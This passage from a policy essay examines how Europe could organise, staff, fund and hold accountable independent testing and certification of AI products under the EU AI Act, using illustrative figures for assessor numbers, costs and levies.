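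A network's weakness is that each member depends on its own government for money. France could offer a large laboratory, while other countries might offer a few officials. If members did not have to accept one another's results, a provider could need to have its product tested in up to 27 countries instead of one. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Commissioner Henna Virkkunen has called for closer cooperation between national AI safety bodies, but a network for product testing would also need binding rules.

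Under the mixed model, public bodies write the tests and private firms carry them out. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for checking the security of products such as smart cards, work roughly this way. Licensed laboratories test products against shared criteria, and a public body usually issues the certificate. The main risk, which the scheme also illustrates, is that certification is slow and expensive. The UK government cites a 2021 survey in which certification took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred many firms. An AI provider might release several new versions in that time.

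The mixed model still seems the best fit for most European products, because it can use existing notified bodies and laboratories. It requires a public authority to assign the assessor, because a lenient firm can overlook a bad result even when the methods are precise. It also requires part of the test data to stay secret from providers.

A few systems should go to a public laboratory instead. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a way to decide who should develop tests for advanced models, which is also useful for choosing between laboratories. They first ask which organisations have the skills, money, model access and security clearance to do the work. They then ask which of these would be suitable, given their incentives and the harm a poor test could allow. By this reasoning, a private laboratory could film volunteers to test the stadium cameras, while a public one should test police face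 recognition that uses a confidential watchlist.

### Where the published proposals differ

Several organisations have proposed ways to build up independent testing, and most want public money to support a private market. Soder and Oueslati, writing for the think tank interface, want the AI Office to accredit and supervise evaluators of general-purpose models. They also want the EU and its member states to pay for competitions and grants, and to build their own evaluation teams. They argue that outside tests of models would help small companies most, because these companies build products on models they cannot examine themselves.

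Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* puts more weight on finished products, calling assurance "most critical at the systems level". Its twelve recommendations to policymakers include support for public AI safety institutes, better access for outside assessors and ways to establish justified trust in those assessors. Both positions are reasonable because model tests and product tests find different faults. If a language model misreads letters in Romanian, one test of the model could warn a hundred companies, but no test of the model would reveal that a city stops paying housing benefit during a check.

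*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* covers both levels. Its authors, who write for themselves and not for the OECD, recommend five steps:

1. Balance common tests with tests adapted to different languages, cultures and uses.
2. Test throughout a system's life.
3. Train qualified examiners and explain results to different audiences, including the people affected.
4. Adapt tests to each company's role and to the technology, including agents.
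5. Develop the tests through an efficient process that is open to industry, governments, academics and civil society.

Few people would object to any of these steps, partly because the roadmap does not specify who should pay or who should decide when the participants disagree. The answers largely determine whether an assessor is free to fail a product.

### How many assessors would Europe need?

The number of full-time assessors is the number of systems per year, multiplied by the days each assessment takes and divided by the days one assessor works in a year. Nobody yet knows the first two figures. Suppose 1,000 systems a year need an outside assessment, each takes 30 person-days, and an assessor works 200 days a year. Europe would then need 1,000 × 30 / 200 = 150 assessors. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions, all of which are illustrative:

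| Change to the assumptions | Calculation | Assessors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 × 30 / 200 | 150 |
| Simpler assessments of 10 days | 1,000 × 10 / 200 | 50 |
| Harder assessments of 60 days | 1,000 × 60 / 200 | 300 |
| 5,000 systems a year | 5,000 × 30 / 200 | 750 |
| Training and administration take up 80 of the 200 days | 1,000 × 30 / 120 | 250 |
| All 1,000 systems arrive within six months | 1,000 × 30 / 100 | 300 |

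The UK has 12,500 people working in AI assurance, far more than even 300, but many of them could not do this job. UK firms told the government that they struggle to find staff who understand machine learning, law and standards. The Alan Turing Institute's research for the same roadmap found that auditors must also judge a system's wider effects on society. It also found that firms mostly train auditors in-house because suitable courses are scarce or expensive.

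The total also doesn't show shortages in particular fields. If only 30 of the 1,000 systems recognise emotions, Europe needs the equivalent of four or five assessors for them. Split among four certifiers, that is about one person each, so one resignation could stop a certifier's work in that field for months. Public laboratories could employ rare specialists and lend them to private assessors.

Random checks on systems that providers assess themselves would need fewer people. Suppose there are 10,000 such systems, authorities examine 5% of them each year, and each examination takes 15 working days. If an assessor works 200 days a year, this would require 500 × 15 / 200 = 37.5 assessors, or about 1.4 per member state. A provider would be unlikely to be checked in any one year, so the penalty for a false declaration would have to be high.

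The cost to a small provider is harder to estimate. At €1,000 per person-day, a 30-day assessment would cost €30,000. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. At €1,000 a day, that verification budget would pay for 3 to 7.5 days of work. Either the Commission expected much lighter checks, or 30 days is too high an estimate.

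A study for the Commission in the same year estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. This could burden a start-up much more than the assessment itself. All these estimates are more than five years old and predate the final text of the Act and the widespread use of large language models.

The European Union amendment of July 2026 should reduce some of the costs. Small and medium-sized firms can use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which notified bodies must accept. They can also simplify parts of their quality management system, but only if they have no partner or linked enterprises. A start-up partly owned by a larger company might not qualify for this second simplification, even if it has only ten employees.

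### Who should choose and pay the assessor?

Letting AI providers pay for their own assessments does less harm if an authority chooses the assessor and fixes the fee, because providers then cannot reward leniency with more work. The EU already does part of this for a few systems, where the Commission assigns the notified body and the provider pays it directly. It could extend this arrangement to all notified bodies without creating a new fund, but providers would lose the freedom to pick an assessor they know.

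*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that the largest AI companies pay into a common fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose models, or roughly $10 million to $50 million based on the $19 billion to $100 billion that the paper cites for top companies. An independent non-profit organisation would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors who worked with one company would have to rotate after a set period.

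This would remove the direct commercial tie between an assessor and the company it evaluates. But the plan relies on voluntary contributions, and the first money would come from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Assessors would know that a company could stop paying if it disliked its assessment. It would be safer to finance the fund through a levy set in law.

A levy based on sales could also suit ordinary products. Suppose the 1,000 assessments cost €30 million in total. Small providers make 900 of the systems, each with sales of €1 million, and large providers make 100, each with sales of €50 million. A levy of about 0.51% on the combined sales of €5.9 billion would cover the cost. A small provider would pay around €5,100 per system instead of a flat fee of €30,000, and a large one around €254,000. Large providers would object that they were subsidising their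 competitors. The objection would be reasonable, because sales are only a rough measure of how many people a product could harm, but a flat fee might drive some small providers out of the market.

Taxpayers will have to fund some of the work in any design. Under the amended Act, the AI Office can recover its supervision and enforcement costs from companies that break the rules. This is fair, but most random checks should find no fault and so bring in no money. An office that depended on recovered costs would have a reason to look only where it expected violations. New test methods need public money too, because competitors can copy a method that one laboratory has paid to develop. The UK has set aside £11 million for new ways of assessing highly capable systems, with applications due to open in spring 2026.

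### Accrediting firms or licensing people

The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of assessors: certifying individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting firms. For the stadium cameras, that would mean certifying the engineer who runs the test, certifying the procedure for comparing errors between groups, or accrediting the testing company. The government chose to start with individuals because it judged the market too immature and the standards too few to certify processes or accredit firms. A consortium will write a code of ethics and a skills framework, and later work towards a professional register. The plan did not include certifying the AI products themselves.

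For *Going pro?*, a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked 15 professionals and other experts what would make credentials for AI assessors worthwhile. Nearly all supported some form of certification or accreditation, but they disagreed about who should provide it, and many suggested their own organisation. *Going pro?* recommends separate tracks for different specialisms, so that someone qualified to assess hiring software would not automatically be qualified to assess medical devices.

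The interviewees also saw several ways credentials could fail. Clients may be unable to tell a rigorous certificate from a superficial one. If experienced assessors do not apply, a certificate could come to suggest inexperience. Skills also become outdated quickly, so a licence earned on older prediction software would be little evidence of someone's ability to test agents. Accrediting firms does not solve this if the underlying standard is weak. One interviewee complained that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount".

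Europe already accredits firms and should continue to, because only a firm can guarantee secure laboratories, insurance and independence from clients. Licensing the lead assessor who signs the report would also help. If a certifier loses its designation for approving bad products, its staff can take the same habits to a competitor, but an authority could withdraw the responsible assessor's licence. Two of the interviewees also wanted regulators to act against malpractice. Only the person who signs should need a licence, since testing benefits software may also require a debt adviser or a tenant who could not pass an engineering exam.

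### Publishing results and protecting people who find faults

Many people may assume that AI products have passed more checks than they have. Groves and her co-authors cite a UK survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must have a certificate before they reach the market. A public results sheet for every high-risk system would help. It could list the version tested, the errors for each group, the access the assessor had, and who chose and paid the assessor. If nobody independent had tested the product, the sheet should make that clear at the top.

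Providers may fear that publishing bad results would penalise those who test early. This is a good reason to keep tests during development confidential, including those at the TEFs. It is a much weaker reason to keep the final assessment confidential, because a football club or a city needs to know how often the product it is buying makes mistakes. The public should also be able to see when a notified body has refused a certificate, once any appeal is over.

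People who notice problems now have more ways to report them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a complaint form for systems that the AI Office supervises, a secure channel for people who work with AI providers, and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. Koivula and Tlaie want a similar channel for assessors whom a company pressures, with sanctions for companies that retaliate.

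None of these channels protects outside researchers from being sued over how they found a fault. A legal safe harbour could do so, on conditions borrowed from software security. Researchers would have to collect no more personal data than necessary, avoid disrupting the service, and give the provider a fixed time, perhaps 90 days, to fix the fault before publication. The authority could shorten this period if the fault was harming people in the meantime. A tenants' union could then test a benefits program with invented applications, as long as it told the city which were invented before a caseworker spent time on them.

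### Who pays when a certified product causes harm?

The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data caused by a defect, even if they were not careless. Someone injured by a faulty medical system could claim under it. The directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so a tenant whose rent money arrives six weeks late would have to rely on data protection law, discrimination law or national rules on the liability of public bodies. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI.

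Whether a certifier must also compensate people harmed by a product it certified depends mainly on national law, as the different outcomes of the PIP breast implant cases show. Without any liability, a certifier would lose little by being careless, but unlimited liability would go too far. If a certifier earns €30,000 for an assessment and has a 1% chance of facing a €5 million claim, the expected cost of the claim is €50,000. It would have to refuse the work or charge far more.

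A sensible compromise would make certifiers liable, up to a fixed amount, if they skipped a required test or ignored a clear warning. They would have to carry insurance for at least that amount. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will also offer lower premiums to companies whose models pass credible outside assessments. This is plausible for products with many small, similar accidents, which insurers can price from past claims. As Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge, it is harder for general-purpose models, where one failure could cause losses in many countries at once.

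### Giving affected people a say

People affected by AI have some access to the EU's advisory bodies but little power over testing. The AI Board has one representative from each member state, and according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), it only advises and coordinates. An Advisory Forum brings together industry, start-ups, smaller firms and civil society. The Commission appointed its members for two-year terms, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). Two years is short for this work, since most AI standards are still drafts more than three years after the Commission requested them. A member could leave before any standard they worked on is finished.

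Affected groups would have more influence if they helped make specific decisions, such as which errors a public test method measures and which groups it compares. They could be paid and given technical support for this work. A public authority should still set the final limit, because it also has to consider people who benefit from the product.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights could influence which products get checked. By June 2026 all 27 member states had named these bodies under the AI Act, although many had not decided who would supervise AI products. Equality bodies and similar authorities hear from people who would never write to a testing laboratory. If authorities carried out 500 checks a year, they could reserve 100 for products that these bodies nominated and choose the other 400 at random. An equality body that kept hearing from seasonal workers about a benefits program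 could then have it tested without first proving that it discriminates.
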